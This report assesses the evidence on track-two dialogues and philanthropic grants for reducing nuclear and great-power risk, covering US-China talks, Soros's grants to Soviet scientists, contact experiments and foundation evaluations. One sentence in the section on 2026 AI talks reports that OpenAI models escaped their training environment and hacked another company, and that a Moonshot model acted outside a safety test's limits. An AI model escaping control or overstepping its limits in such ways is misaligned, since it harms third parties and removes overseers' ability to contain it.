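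Even if the scholars did speak at a track two meeting, theirs was one of several warnings. Suppose each of the four sources of warnings in the timeline (scholars, military officials, state media and foreign press reports) had an independent 50 percent chance of prompting the Pentagon to reassure China. The combined chance would have been 94 percent with the scholars and 88 percent without them. Esper had already ordered a separate secret channel to the Chinese military in mid-2020, based on intelligence. The scholars may have warned the Pentagon early, but it would very probably have reassured China without them.

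### Reassurances about Taiwan

At the revived nuclear dialogue in Shanghai, the American delegates raised the possibility that China might use or threaten to use nuclear weapons if it were losing a war over Taiwan. Two of them told Reuters (*US confirms informal nuclear talks with China*, 2024) that the Chinese delegates replied that they would not make nuclear threats. One of them, Santoro, said the Chinese were "absolutely convinced" that they could win without nuclear weapons.

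The US State Department confirmed that the talks had taken place, but not what the Chinese side had said. It added that such meetings could not replace official ones. Both witnesses came from the American side, and Santoro had organised the meeting, so he benefits if people think it produced something important. But the claim specifies a date, a place and who was in the room, and several of those people could contradict it.

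The reassurance is weak because the Americans had asked what China would do if it were losing, and the Chinese answered that it would win. If Chinese leaders lost that confidence during a war, they would also lose that reason for restraint. China has also promised for decades never to use nuclear weapons first, so the delegates risked nothing by repeating official policy. Their confidence may have been more useful information. An American planner who learned that Chinese experts expected an easy conventional victory would have reason to worry more about a war over Taiwan, even while worrying less about a nuclear one.

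The meeting did not protect official contacts either. The governments had briefly restarted their own nuclear talks, but China suspended them in July 2024 to protest American arms sales to Taiwan. According to the same Reuters report in Dawn, the Pentagon estimated at the time that China had 500 operational warheads and would probably have more than 1,000 by 2030. China did not change its plans to expand its arsenal after the talks in Shanghai. It would be unfair to expect that from a single meeting, but the lack of change limits what the reassurance can prove.

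### Official talks on AI in 2026

Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing in May 2026 that their governments would start talks on AI safety. Two months later, Chow (2026) reported in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* that few details had appeared. American officials announced an AI dialogue and a channel for reporting incidents shortly before the leaders met again in Washington in September. But Kelly and colleagues note that the summit ended without a formal agreement on AI.

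The announcement may have overstated what existed. Jeffrey Prescott of the Carnegie Endowment, who opposes the administration's approach, argues in *Trump Had the Chance to Address U.S.-China AI Safety* (2026) that the leaders achieved almost nothing. He cites reports that the channel might only mean that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and a Chinese vice premier would answer each other's calls. Another report described a more formal plan that Trump had not approved and China had not committed to. Trump said after the summit that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China agreed.

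Trump had ruled out international regulation before the summit, telling the United Nations General Assembly on 22 September that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme to control" AI. At the state dinner two days later he brought Xi together with the heads of AI and technology companies, but Prescott notes that this was not to negotiate safety rules. A channel for reporting incidents is compatible with Trump's position, because it would not restrict what companies build. The "red lines" that Guest and Williams want dialogues to discuss would be much harder to reconcile with that position.

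No published account seems to trace any of these steps back to a dialogue. The closest evidence of a link involves the National Committee on American Foreign Policy (NCAFP). Thornton and Sparkman report that its American and Chinese experts met in May, just before the Beijing summit. In June, NCAFP (2026) recommended "high-level communication channels" for incidents involving AI, and three months later Washington announced such a channel. But the same sentence in the report also called for channels for incidents at sea, in space and in cyberspace, and experts who make enough sensible recommendations will see some adopted even if they had no influence. The presidents had also already agreed to hold AI talks when the report came out.

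Recent events explain the official interest at least as well as the dialogues do. In April the American company Anthropic released Mythos, a model with unprecedented ability to carry out cyberattacks, which alarmed officials in both countries. In July a group of OpenAI's models escaped from their training environment and hacked another company, and a model from the Chinese company Moonshot later acted outside the limits of a safety test, according to the German Marshall Fund's *A Small Opening for Global AI Safety* (2026). Officials who read about such incidents did not need the dialogues to learn that AI could cause an international crisis. The dialogues might still have given them ideas about what to do, and an official could show this by producing a dialogue paper that resembled the government's plan.

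A few weeks after the Beijing summit, Hass and Edelman recorded their conversation about the Brookings dialogue. They were friends interviewing each other on their own organisation's podcast, and they discussed the agreement to hold AI talks at length, but neither claimed that their dialogue had helped bring it about. Hass said that after seven years he had learned to expect long periods without progress followed by sudden improvements. Many dialogues probably follow this pattern, but it makes his own hard to judge.

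Hass also called the Biden administration's only round of official AI talks, held in Geneva in May 2024, "shambolic". Each side arrived with a different idea of the agenda. This complicates the unnamed official's account of the 2023 summit, in which track two put AI on the leaders' list by making officials comfortable with it. Officials were still unprepared six months after the summit, even though experts from both countries had been discussing AI for about five years. Either the experts' work had not reached the people who planned the Geneva talks, or it had not helped them.

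### Whether dialogues can replace leadership

Supporters often argue that dialogues matter most when governments stop talking. The Nuclear Threat Initiative made this case in September 2026, writing that "official communication channels are down". That was at best an exaggeration, since Trump and Xi had met in May and were about to meet again, and Stars and Stripes (2026) had reported in July on renewed military contacts. Channels on nuclear security may well have been closed, which would make the initiative's dialogue valuable, but the initiative raises money for dialogue and so has a reason to overstate the lack of official contact.

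Chinese sources disagree about how much unofficial talks can do alone. In 2009, Kissinger and Tang Jiaxuan, a former Chinese state councillor, started a series of talks that Beijing Review (2023), a state magazine, calls a crucial step towards mutual understanding. That favourable judgement cannot be tested. An article on China-US Focus, a website for Chinese and American commentary, blames the poor results of unofficial exchanges during the pandemic partly on video calls and partly on the lack of clear authorisation from the two governments. This fits RAND's finding that mistrust between the two countries weakens such dialogues.

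Scott Kennedy, a China specialist at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, takes part in a dialogue on economics that includes AI. He told NPR that such talks show each side how the other might react, but that they need some support from both governments to work. He saw a shortage of leadership in September 2026, and said, "Track Twos don't fill that vacuum." He thinks they can gain time and prepare for official talks, but can't solve the largest problems on their own. Like the other witnesses, Kennedy has an interest in making dialogues look important, so his doubts are more persuasive than their praise.

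## Statistical studies and experiments

People who attend a dialogue cannot observe what would have happened without it. Statistical studies try to estimate this by comparing cases in which outsiders stepped in with similar cases in which they did not. Nobody appears to have published such a study of unofficial dialogues between great powers. Organisers keep the meetings confidential, and no government would let a researcher randomly choose which of its experts may talk to a rival. The closest evidence comes from research on mediators, on grants to scientists after the Soviet collapse, and on contact between hostile groups.

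### Official and unofficial mediation

Böhmelt (2010), in *The effectiveness of tracks of diplomacy strategies in third-party interventions*, made the first large statistical comparison of official mediators (states and international organisations) and unofficial ones (including private individuals and non-governmental organisations). Official mediation tended to work better, which Böhmelt attributes to greater leverage and resources. Combining the two could work better than either alone.

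A simple count of successes would have been misleading, because mediators tend to go to the harder conflicts. Suppose that half of 100 conflicts are easy, with a 60 percent chance of ending without a mediator, and half are hard, with a 20 percent chance. Mediators go to 40 hard conflicts and 10 easy ones, and raise the chance of ending each by 10 percentage points. On average, 19 of the 50 conflicts with a mediator end, against 26 of the 50 without one, so mediation appears harmful even though it improved the odds in every conflict where it was used.

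Böhmelt addressed this selection effect with a Heckman selection model, which links two equations. The first estimates how likely each conflict was to attract a mediator. The second estimates what makes mediation succeed, correcting for unrecorded differences between conflicts that attracted mediators and those that did not. The correction is most reliable when researchers can find a factor that affects whether mediators come but not whether they succeed. Such factors are rare, and the results can depend heavily on the choice of model.

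A standard Heckman model also corrects for which conflicts get a mediator, but not for which kind of mediator they get. If governments leave the most hopeless conflicts to charities and retired diplomats, unofficial mediators will fail more often even if they are just as skilled as official ones. On combined efforts, *Disaggregating Mediations* (2011) argues that adding mediators helps only up to a point, and that mediators who distrust each other are less effective.

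A donor can learn little from Böhmelt's results about how well US-China dialogues work, because great-power rivalry differs from these mediated conflicts. A mediator is a third party, whereas most US-China dialogues bring together experts from the two rivals. No outside state has much leverage over Washington or Beijing. Success is also easier to see in a mediated conflict, where the parties either reach a settlement or keep fighting, than in a rivalry where the aim is to prevent a war that may never happen. The results do give some support to using unofficial talks alongside official ones rather than in their place.

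### Soros's grants to Soviet scientists

The best measurement of what a private donor achieved comes from a programme that paid scientists in the former Soviet Union. After the Soviet Union collapsed, Western governments feared that its weapons scientists would sell their knowledge. The Nunn-Lugar law funded the dismantling of weapons, and other American programmes tried to find the scientists peaceful work. According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Politics, bureaucracy, and the proliferation of nuclear knowledge*, these programmes were based on the assumption that "a financially desperate weapons scientist is a proliferation risk".

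In December 1992 the financier George Soros promised $100 million for former Soviet scientists and created the International Science Foundation to distribute it. He mainly wanted to save Soviet science, though he also worried about emigration. The foundation's first programme gave $500, about a year's salary, to basic scientists who had published at least three articles in leading journals between 1988 and 1993. Soros wanted the money to arrive quickly, so the foundation used this rule instead of judging individual proposals.

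In *Saving Soviet Science*, Ganguli (2011) used the grant program's eligibility rule to compare similar scientists. A physicist with one article in 1988 and two in 1992 qualified for a grant, but one with an article in 1987 and two in 1992 did not, though the two were probably much alike in talent and ambition. Ganguli found 543 scientists who had just qualified and 386 who had just missed. The two groups had similar careers and earlier publication records, although slightly more of those who qualified lived in Russia.

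Qualifying did not fully determine who received a grant, because many qualified scientists never applied and the records contained errors. About 26 percent of those who narrowly qualified received a grant, against 11 percent of those who narrowly missed. Ganguli therefore divided the difference in results between the groups by this 15-point difference in the share with grants. For example, if those who qualified published 0.3 more articles on average, the estimated effect of each grant would be 0.3/0.15, or 2 articles. The table gives her main estimates, which also use data on scientists further from the qualifying line.

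| Outcome | Average among scientists who just missed | Estimated effect of a $500 grant | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Articles, 1994–97 | 1.7 | +1.9 | 0.3 |
| Articles, 1998–2002 | 1.9 | +2.9 | 1.4 |
| Still publishing, 1994–97 | 60% | +8 points | 11 points |
| Still publishing, 1998–2002 | 50% | +41 points | 17 points |
| Moved abroad after 1993, among those still publishing | 10% | −12 points | 7 points |

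Researchers usually want an effect to be at least twice as large as its standard error, which shows how much an estimate could vary by chance, before they trust it. By that test, the grants clearly raised output in the short run and probably kept people in science in the longer run. The effect on staying in science was larger outside Moscow, where scientists had fewer other sources of money. The published version of the study (Ganguli 2017) reports that over 28,000 scientists received grants, and that the grants more than doubled publications among those near the line. At $500 each, that many grants would cost about $14 million.

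The effect on emigration matters more for security, but the evidence for it is much weaker. The overall estimate could be due to chance. Among scientists in Moscow, Ganguli estimated that a grant reduced emigration by 32 percentage points, which is statistically significant. Grants may have reduced emigration there, but an effect that large is hard to believe, because only about 10 percent of the scientists who had just missed a grant and were still publishing moved abroad. The estimate could be right only if emigration would otherwise have been far more common among the Moscow scientists whose grants depended on the rule.

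Another of the foundation's grants may even have encouraged emigration. It gave $1,000 to the research teams of about 2,000 top scientists. When Ganguli compared team leaders with similar scientists whose teams got nothing, the leaders published about 8 percent more but were 5.7 percentage points more likely to move abroad. She suggests that the money kept them productive, so they still had a chance of getting a job abroad.

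Emigration is a poor measure of danger for a donor worried about weapons. Ganguli counted any foreign address on a scientist's publications, so a move to Boston counted the same as a move to Tehran. Many scientists went to the United States, Israel or Europe, where few people would consider them a threat. The grants also went to basic researchers, many of whom knew nothing useful about weapons. In *Who Leaves and Who Stays?*, a study of over 15,000 Russian scientists, Ganguli found that emigrants were younger and more productive than those who stayed. Scientists with barely three articles in five years were therefore unlike those most likely to leave.

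Soros had meant his grants as a stopgap until other donors could offer permanent support. According to Gwynne's *George Soros Reduces Scope Of His International Science Foundation*, they had not followed with more permanent grants by the time Soros scaled the foundation back, about three years after its creation.

### Whether Western grants made scientists less willing to help hostile states

Ganguli's study measures some effects of private money, but not its effect on the spread of weapons. Deborah Yarsike Ball, an analyst at the Lawrence Livermore weapons laboratory, and the sociologist Theodore Gerber surveyed Russian scientists for *Russian Scientists and Rogue States* (2005) and found that one-fifth would consider working in a state that the United States regarded as hostile and likely to seek weapons of mass destruction.

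The survey covered 602 physicists, chemists and biologists between November 2002 and January 2003. According to the Wilson Center's *Will Russian Scientists Go Rogue?*, an account of a talk by Ball, 21 percent of them would consider moving to Iran, Iraq, Syria or North Korea to work. The figure was 12 percent among those who had received a Western grant and 25 percent among those who had not. Ball concluded that "the programs work."

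The grants halved the scientists' willingness to go if they caused the whole difference, but they were not given out at random. Scientists who distrusted the West may have been less likely to apply for its money and more willing to work in Iran. Western donors may also have chosen better scientists, who had more attractive prospects elsewhere. Comparing recipients with rejected applicants would have been fairer, since both groups had wanted the money. But the 25 percent figure combines rejected applicants, who made up only 12 percent of the sample (about 72 people), with scientists who had never applied.

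Recipients also had a reason to give reassuring answers. Interviewers told scientists that the study would evaluate Western aid programmes (Gerber and Ball 2008, *Scientists in a Changed Institutional Environment*), so a scientist who hoped for another grant might not admit to an interest in North Korea. The interviewers promised confidentiality, which would have reduced this problem but probably did not remove it.

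Scientists with Western grants were also less willing to go than those who had received only Russian ones. Something besides income may therefore have mattered, such as regular contact with foreign colleagues. If contact did matter, that would be encouraging for donors who fund dialogues. But Russian grants were fairly small, so the amount of money could explain the difference.

The survey missed many of the people who mattered most. Russia's atomic energy ministry refused access to its institutes, so the sample came from "open" institutes that did both civilian and military research. Interviewers also had to replace 130 originally selected scientists who were working abroad or somewhere distant, so the survey left out people who had already gone. In 2004 Gerber and Ball arranged interviews with another 600 scientists at closed biological institutes. The institutes insisted that their own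 employees ask the questions, and Gerber and Ball left those answers out of their 2008 article because the interviewers probably knew the people they questioned.

Most of the money at issue was also not clearly private. The State Department paid for the survey to evaluate the International Science and Technology Centers, a programme founded by the European Union, Japan, Russia and the United States. Gerber and Ball say that officials never pressed them to shape the results. By the end of 2007 the programme had spent $785 million supporting 69,218 people, or about $11,300 each, more than twenty times Soros's individual grant.

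Aid also reached people who posed less danger. Digges (2008) reported that congressional auditors found that money from an American programme for weapons scientists often went to people too young to have worked on Soviet weapons. Scientists could also spread dangerous knowledge without emigrating, which a survey question about moving abroad would not detect. Parrish and Robinson (2000) described the training of foreign specialists at institutions in Russia as a growing problem. In 1998 the Russian government closed a course for Iranian students in St Petersburg on national security grounds.

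Despite these problems, the two studies come closest to measuring the effect of private money on a security risk. Ganguli studied Soros's private grants and had a credible comparison group, but she measured scientists' careers, not the risk that weapons would spread. Ball and Gerber asked about that risk, but they mixed private and government grants and had a weaker comparison. A donor who claims that Soros made the spread of weapons less likely must assume that his $500 grants changed scientists' intentions as other Western grants appear to have done, which is plausible but which neither study tested.

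### Experiments on contact between hostile groups

The case for dialogues often rests on the idea that people become less hostile when they meet. The psychologist Gordon Allport set out this "contact hypothesis" in 1954. He thought contact would reduce prejudice most when the groups met as equals, shared a goal, cooperated to reach it and had the authorities' support. A well-run track two dialogue can meet all four conditions, at least when both governments approve of it.

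In 2006 Thomas Pettigrew and Linda Tropp combined 515 studies, with about 250,000 participants in 38 countries. Founders Pledge quotes their main result, an average correlation (r) of −0.215 between contact and prejudice. The minus sign means that people with more contact tend to be less prejudiced. Contact accounts for about 5 percent of the variation in prejudice (r² = 0.046). If contact and prejudice both followed a bell curve, about 57 percent of people with below-average contact would have above-average prejudice, compared with 43 percent of people with above-average contact.

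That pattern is real, but it does not show that contact caused the difference, because less prejudiced people may seek more contact. In *The contact hypothesis re-evaluated*, Paluck, Green and Green (2019) noted that only 5 percent of the 515 studies were experiments. They searched for studies that assigned contact at random and measured its effects at least a day later, and found only 27. Thirteen of these used college students, and none tested interracial contact among people over 25. The average effect was still positive, but Paluck and colleagues concluded that it was not yet clear whether contact works as a policy tool.

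Lowe (2025), in *Has Intergroup Contact Delivered?*, applied a stricter test by using only experiments whose researchers had publicly stated their main outcomes before analysing the results. He did this because studies with disappointing results often go unpublished, and researchers who measure many outcomes may emphasise the ones that look best. He found 41 experiments that qualified, with 39,623 participants in 23 countries.

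| Review | Evidence | Average reduction in prejudice, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| Pettigrew and Tropp | 515 studies, mostly surveys | 0.43 |
| Paluck and colleagues | 27 experiments with delayed measurement | 0.39 |
| Lowe | 41 pre-registered experiments | 0.08 |

A standard deviation measures how widely people's scores differ. An effect of 0.08 standard deviations would raise the share of people who give a friendly answer to a yes-or-no question from 50 to 54 percent. Contact also improved participants' attitudes towards the people they had met more than their attitudes towards the whole group. Trust at Pugwash also seems to have stayed among the participants.

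Lowe also found that in-person experiments that met all four of Allport's conditions worked no better than the rest. Online contact had effects 0.25 standard deviations larger than in-person contact. Only seven of the experiments were online, and they differed from the others in many ways, so this is a weak reason to replace in-person dialogues with video calls. Still, experiments have not confirmed most organisers' belief that people must meet face to face.

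The typical experiment also involved much less contact than a dialogue. Half provided an hour of contact or less, and half introduced each participant to only one member of the other group. Experts at a track two dialogue may talk for a week and keep meeting for years, which could have a larger effect. But intensive contact does not guarantee a larger effect. In northern Nigeria, Scacco and Warren put young Christian and Muslim men into computer classes for 16 weeks, some mixed and some with only one religion. They found no change in prejudice. Men in the mixed classes did discriminate less than men in the single-religion classes, but only because the single-religion classes had made discrimination worse.

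Other researchers have tested mixed football teams in Iraq and job training for locals and migrants in Afghanistan. These trials are more relevant than studies of American roommates because they took place in countries with recent wars. However, their participants belonged to communities that live near each other, where people who become more tolerant can reduce tension directly, whereas an arms-control expert also has to persuade a government.

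### American policymakers and Chinese partners

Few experiments involve people who help make foreign policy. An exception is *Geopolitics in the Evaluation of International Scientific Collaboration* (Furnas, Jia and colleagues, 2026), which surveyed 1,249 current and former American officials, think-tank experts and scholars of international relations. Each respondent read about a proposed scientific project that had passed peer review and involved no classified work. The descriptions differed in research field and in whether the foreign partner was in Germany or China.

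| Response from the policy group | German partner | Chinese partner |
|---|---|---|
| Fund without conditions | 68% | 28% |
| Fund with conditions | 30% | 60% |
| Do not fund | 2% | 13% |

The researchers assigned the partner's country at random, so the country must have caused the difference. They repeated the experiment with 7,154 scientists in the United States and found a smaller gap. Of these scientists, 48 percent gave unconditional support to the German project and 30 percent to the Chinese one. Only about 4.5 percent of the scientists they contacted completed the survey, so those with strong views may be overrepresented.

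Scientists who had worked with colleagues in China showed almost the same gap as those who had not. If contact built general trust, the gap should have been smaller among those who had collaborated. This evidence is only suggestive, because the earlier collaborations were not randomly assigned and some of the scientists may have had bad experiences. Respondents could also like their Chinese colleagues and still worry about how China's government would use the research.

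Most of the policy group, however, would fund a Chinese partnership if it came with safeguards, and scientists most often demanded that the Chinese partner have no military ties. Scientists were also more likely to require a Chinese project than a German one to serve a common good such as health or climate research. Many Americans who would oppose closer ties in general may therefore accept cooperation on a shared danger. But dialogues about nuclear weapons or military AI would not meet the scientists' most common demand, because they need participants who know their armed forces well.

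### From changed attitudes to fewer disasters

Even a clear change in attitudes may have little effect on policy. Suppose a committee of nine officials is deciding whether to support an agreement, and each is equally likely to vote for or against it. One official then attends a dialogue, which raises her chance of voting in favour from 50 to 54 percent, the average effect in Lowe's review. Her vote changes the outcome only if the other eight split evenly, which happens about 27 percent of the time, so the chance that the committee approves the agreement rises from 50 to about 51 percent. The effect could be much larger if she also persuades her colleagues, so passing ideas on to other officials matters more than the change in her own views.

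Results for ordinary people may not apply to senior experts either. A retired general probably knows more about the other country than a student knows about a new roommate, so he has fewer false beliefs to correct. He also has a professional duty to consider the worst case. But dialogue participants can influence many more people than a student can, so a small change in the right person could matter more than a large change in a whole classroom. Contact experiments cannot show which difference matters more, because almost none included senior experts.

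The hardest inference is from common events to rare ones. Ball and Gerber's survey suggested that thousands of scientists like those interviewed might have considered working for a hostile state, but few went further. Schweitzer (2000) wrote in *Swords into Market Shares* that few Russian weapons scientists had sold secrets, although tens of thousands had left their laboratories to become traders and handymen. Yet the National Academies warned that one or two people like Klaus Fuchs, the physicist who gave atomic secrets to the Soviet Union, could do serious damage. A programme could make thousands of scientists less willing to work for a hostile state and still fail to stop the one who would do that damage.

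Great-power war is rarer still. Founders Pledge estimates a one-in-three chance of such a war over a century, or about 0.4 percent a year. If dialogues cut this risk by a tenth, a researcher would need about 370,000 years of observation with dialogues, and as many without, to have a good chance of detecting the difference by the usual statistical standards.

Researchers can therefore measure only the steps that are supposed to make war less likely, such as whether participants brief officials or later enter government. A donor with more qualified young experts than places at a dialogue could choose participants at random and follow both groups. If attending raised the share who briefed an official within five years from 20 to 30 percent, the study would need about 290 people in each group to detect the difference. No single dialogue has that many places, so several donors would have to combine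 their results.

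## Funders' own evaluations and cost estimates

A foundation usually has to decide whether to keep funding a dialogue years before historians can see the archives. Its staff have the same difficulty as outside researchers in judging whether the dialogue worked, because wars are rare and the meetings are closed. A policy may also change a decade after the meeting that inspired it, and by then officials, other experts and outside events have all contributed. The Wilson Center calls the effect of foundations' funding on policy "poorly documented and understudied".

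Donors can count outputs exactly, since these are things the grantee does itself, such as holding a meeting. They can sometimes confirm intermediate results, which need somebody else to act, as when an official asks for a briefing or a government adopts wording that experts drafted. The ultimate aim is a lower risk of catastrophe, but nobody can observe the risk itself.

The absence of nuclear war is weak evidence that grants to prevent it worked. In *Time for a Big Philanthropic Bet*, the arms-control scholar Michael Krepon, whose think tank, the Stimson Center, received MacArthur Foundation support, argues that every annual bet the foundation placed on preventing nuclear war succeeded. Founders Pledge's *Global Catastrophic Nuclear Risk* combines published estimates into a chance of nuclear war of about 1 percent a year, though one expert's range is 0.1 to 10 percent. At 1 percent a year,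 there is a 67 percent chance of forty years without a nuclear war even if the grants do nothing. If the grants halve the risk, the chance is 82 percent. Someone who initially thought these two possibilities equally likely should, after forty years without a nuclear war, raise the chance that the grants halved the risk only from 50 to 55 percent.

### MacArthur's bet on bomb material

In 2015 MacArthur gave its nuclear programme the unusually definite goal of ending the production of highly enriched uranium and plutonium, the materials that can fuel a bomb, and eliminating existing stocks. The programme was one of the foundation's "Big Bets", which had time limits and aimed at large changes. Grants would first produce policy ideas, better-informed officials and open channels between rivals. MacArthur expected these to help stabilise, by 2025, the treaties and norms that restrain nuclear weapons,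 so that states could negotiate an agreement on bomb materials by 2030.

After Donald Trump's election in 2016, MacArthur put more money into protecting existing treaties but kept the same expected results. It also hired a consultancy, ORS Impact, to evaluate the programme as it ran. In *2020 Evaluation & Learning Synthesis*, Gienapp, Chew and colleagues (2020) examined a programme of 228 grants worth $100.8 million. They interviewed and surveyed grantees, spoke to officials and other experts, and analysed what members of Congress said and did about nuclear weapons.

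The evaluators found many outputs and some intermediate results. The US government sometimes gave grantees messages and questions to pass on to Iranians or North Koreans in unofficial talks. A representative of US Strategic Command, which controls American nuclear forces, asked for one of the dialogues with Russians. But the talks had not made official diplomacy with Russia or North Korea more productive.

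Grantees made more progress on nuclear material itself. They contributed to the closure of a South Carolina plant for turning plutonium into reactor fuel, and to a decision to fund research on running American submarines without bomb-grade uranium. They also worked on Japan's surplus plutonium and on long-term storage in Finland. These were small steps in individual countries, and the evaluators could not tell whether they made a global agreement more likely.

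MacArthur paid for 18 fellows, nearly all of whom worked in congressional offices. Senators who had hosted a fellow introduced 13 of the 15 nuclear bills in the Senate during the 2019–20 Congress. It is hard to tell how much the fellowships contributed to this, because senators who already cared about nuclear weapons were probably more likely to want a fellow. Gienapp and colleagues gave a similar warning about members of the House.

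The evaluators described most of the progress on treaties and diplomacy as "palliative", meaning that it slowed a decline. The United States had left the Iran deal and two other arms-control treaties, and the system was considerably weaker than when the programme began. The evaluators saw no "clear line of sight" to a stable system by 2025 unless both the world and MacArthur's strategy changed. They also saw no clear path to an agreement on bomb material, because talks on a treaty to stop its production had stalled and grantees seemed poorly placed to restart them.

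A foundation that pays for an evaluation and then publishes bad news deserves some trust. Even so, the favourable findings rest on weaker evidence than the unfavourable ones. Anyone can check that a treaty has collapsed, but the claim that grants slowed the decline depends on whether things would have been worse without them. The evaluators acknowledged that it was difficult to isolate the grants' contribution.

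### The decision to leave

In February 2021 the MacArthur Foundation announced that it would end its nuclear grants in 2023. In *Hard Choices and Inspiring Creativity*, Chang, Kalionzes and Schlater explained that staff could not see how to reach the programme's goals in the time allowed. The foundation describes the evaluation as one of several things its board considered in deciding to end the grants.

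The evaluators stopped collecting data in June 2020, before the presidential election. MacArthur's timetable had assumed that a sympathetic president elected that year would need a full term to stabilise the treaty system. Joe Biden took office in January 2021, and in February the United States and Russia extended New START, the treaty limiting their long-range nuclear weapons. The evaluators had thought the treaty's prospects poor. The extension brought an agreement on plutonium no closer, but it changed some of the circumstances on which the evaluation was based.

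Grantees objected that MacArthur had judged them against the wrong goal. The Arms Control Association's *'A Blow' to Efforts to Reduce Nuclear Risks* called it "puzzling" that the board had not adjusted the goal and moved its money to nuclear work with better prospects. The association had a financial interest, since MacArthur supplied $400,000 a year towards its $1.6 million budget. Krepon complained that the foundation had bet on stopping the production of bomb material and left when the problem persisted.

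The objection is mostly right about the evaluation's limits. No plausible set of grants would have persuaded every nuclear-armed state to give up its plutonium within fifteen years, so missing that target reveals little about whether a dialogue with Russians was worth its cost. MacArthur also warned readers not to treat the evaluation as a judgement on the wider nuclear field. But this does not show that MacArthur should have stayed, because a foundation can reasonably leave useful work for something it expects to do more good. The evaluation did not compare nuclear grants with MacArthur's other causes.

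The MacArthur Foundation's *Nuclear Challenges* later described the 2020 evaluation's findings more generously than the evaluators had, saying that grantees had a "significant impact towards reducing the risk posed by nuclear weapons." The evaluators reported progress on proposals, contacts and a few national decisions, but did not measure the risk.

### MacArthur's final grants

The MacArthur Foundation spent roughly another $30 million as it wound down the programme, bringing the programme's total to $130.2 million, according to Inside Philanthropy's *MacArthur’s Big Bets Are Winding Down*. The largest share went to supporting established organisations. The foundation's *$21 million to support a stronger more diverse nuclear field* also lists grants to bring in new people, study the risks of expanding nuclear power, and challenge deterrence theory, the idea that the threat of retaliation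 prevents nuclear attack.

The MacArthur Foundation's *Nuclear Challenges Capstone Evaluation and Learning Synthesis* (2024) rated progress in each area on a four-point scale. Funding for established organisations received the top rating, "good progress", although fewer than half of the ten recipients had found any replacement funding. Work on deterrence received "some progress", although grantees and experts said the theory had not fundamentally changed. The evaluators also counted 63 diversity policies and practices at organisations funded to bring in new people. MacArthur had shifted its attention away from specific policy changes, so its new targets were easier to reach and count but less directly connected to the risk of war.

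### The Hewlett Foundation's hundred targets

The William and Flora Hewlett Foundation had left the nuclear field several years earlier, after making 128 grants totaling $24.7 million between 2008 and 2014. It had set more than 100 policy targets, including Senate approval of the nuclear test-ban treaty and agreements between the United States and Russia. Its spending averaged less than $250,000 per target.

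In *The William and Flora Hewlett Foundation's Nuclear Security Initiative* (2015), ORS Impact chose to examine where Hewlett's money had made a difference rather than count targets met and missed. The firm later studied whether MacArthur could reach its goals. The Hewlett evaluation gave most prominence to the campaign for New START, which the Senate approved in 2010. Donors had mostly paid for research, and Hewlett added money for advocates, communications training, and coordination. Its grants allowed the Ploughshares Fund to run the campaign, though many interviewees had not known this. ORS Impact thought the new style of campaigning contributed directly to the treaty's success, but that Hewlett was unlikely to have been the sole cause.

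The Carnegie Endowment organised the work on a code of conduct that companies selling nuclear reactors adopted. Interviewees called this achievement "unique" to Hewlett. Credit was easier to assign than for a Senate vote that dozens of groups and the White House all tried to influence, because the code was a finished text and fewer groups claimed credit for it.

The evaluators compared policy change to an iceberg, with treaties and laws above the water and relationships, skills and shared ideas below it. Grantees first told them that work on US-China relations had stalled, but on further questioning said the two countries had moved towards a common language for discussing nuclear security. That may be a real gain, but interviewers who keep asking about hidden progress will find some in almost any programme. The answer would be stronger evidence if grantees had named a common vocabulary as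 their aim before the talks began.

Grantees' written reports were even less reliable. Hewlett's programme officers judged that over 80 percent of grants had met their targets, but ORS Impact doubted that the reports were candid, because a grantee that admitted failure could lose its next grant. The interviews had a similar weakness, since 22 of the 35 people interviewed were grantees, foundation staff or advisers.

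The two evaluations leave very different impressions, largely because the foundations asked different questions. Hewlett would have failed MacArthur's test on the test-ban treaty, which Hewlett kept as a target even after some interviewees thought the political opportunity had passed. MacArthur had useful proposals, open channels and several national decisions to report, all of which would have counted under Hewlett's test.

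### Histories and impact reports

Carnegie Corporation prefers to describe its successes in the words of the people involved. Carnegie Corporation of New York's *Nuclear Threat Initiative* (2011), a newsletter about an organisation to which Carnegie had given nearly $4 million, quotes former secretary of state George Shultz calling the initiative "a huge success". Shultz worked closely with the initiative. The newsletter also quotes praise for Carnegie's support from the initiative's leader, Sam Nunn, who had served on Carnegie's board.

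The newsletter also describes a meeting between American statesmen and Italian officials before Italy hosted the 2009 G-8 summit of large economies. The summit endorsed "creating the conditions for a world without nuclear weapons", and an employee of the initiative says, "We like to think that was a result" of the meeting. But President Barack Obama had made a world without nuclear weapons an American goal that April, which would explain the wording just as well. The initiative can make a stronger claim about the uranium it helped remove from a reactor near Belgrade, which was enough for two and a half bombs, because inspectors could confirm the removal.

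The 2025 report on Founders Pledge's catastrophic-risks fund has a page headed "Your impact in 2025", which gives the number of grantees and the amount of money they received. These figures describe spending rather than impact. The report calls INHR's dialogues one of the "most cost-effective approaches" to shaping international discussion of AI and biological risks, but gives no cost per result. Many of the grants were too recent to have achieved much, so the lack of results doesn't count against them. Still, the report tells donors very little about what works, as opposed to what the fund hopes for.

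### Reasoning without measurements

Founders Pledge writes in its guide to nuclear philanthropy that funders often don't know what would work best and "have no way of finding out". So it relies on rules of thumb that it calls impact multipliers. It favours work on the largest wars, because they would do disproportionate damage, and on the great powers, which could fight them. It also favours strategies that other donors neglect and advocacy that could redirect government money. It advises funders to spread their money across different approaches in case some of their assumptions are wrong.

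The case for neglected work depends on diminishing returns. If each doubling of a strategy's budget adds the same amount of progress, and two equally promising strategies receive $30 million and $1 million a year, an extra dollar does 30 times as much good in the smaller one. That advantage disappears if the smaller one is only a thirtieth as promising, and other donors may have avoided it because it is less promising. Founders Pledge suspects that donors neglected work on limiting a nuclear war after it starts partly for ideological reasons, which would make the neglect an opportunity. Low spending is consistent with either explanation.

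The rules can also count the same advantage more than once. For example, working on great powers and seeking leverage over policy are both attractive partly because large governments control so much. If four favourable features each doubled a grant's value, the grant would be worth 16 times as much as an ordinary one, but if they amounted to only two separate advantages, it would be worth four times as much.

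Many donors also expect a few large successes to justify the rest of their grants. Coefficient Giving calls this "hits-based giving", and the usual example in the nuclear field is the Nunn-Lugar programme. On this view, MacArthur's disappointing bet is weak evidence against its whole line of work. If each grant had a 1 in 200 chance of being a great success, a programme of 228 grants would still have a 32 percent chance of producing none, and one the size of Hewlett's would have a 53 percent chance.

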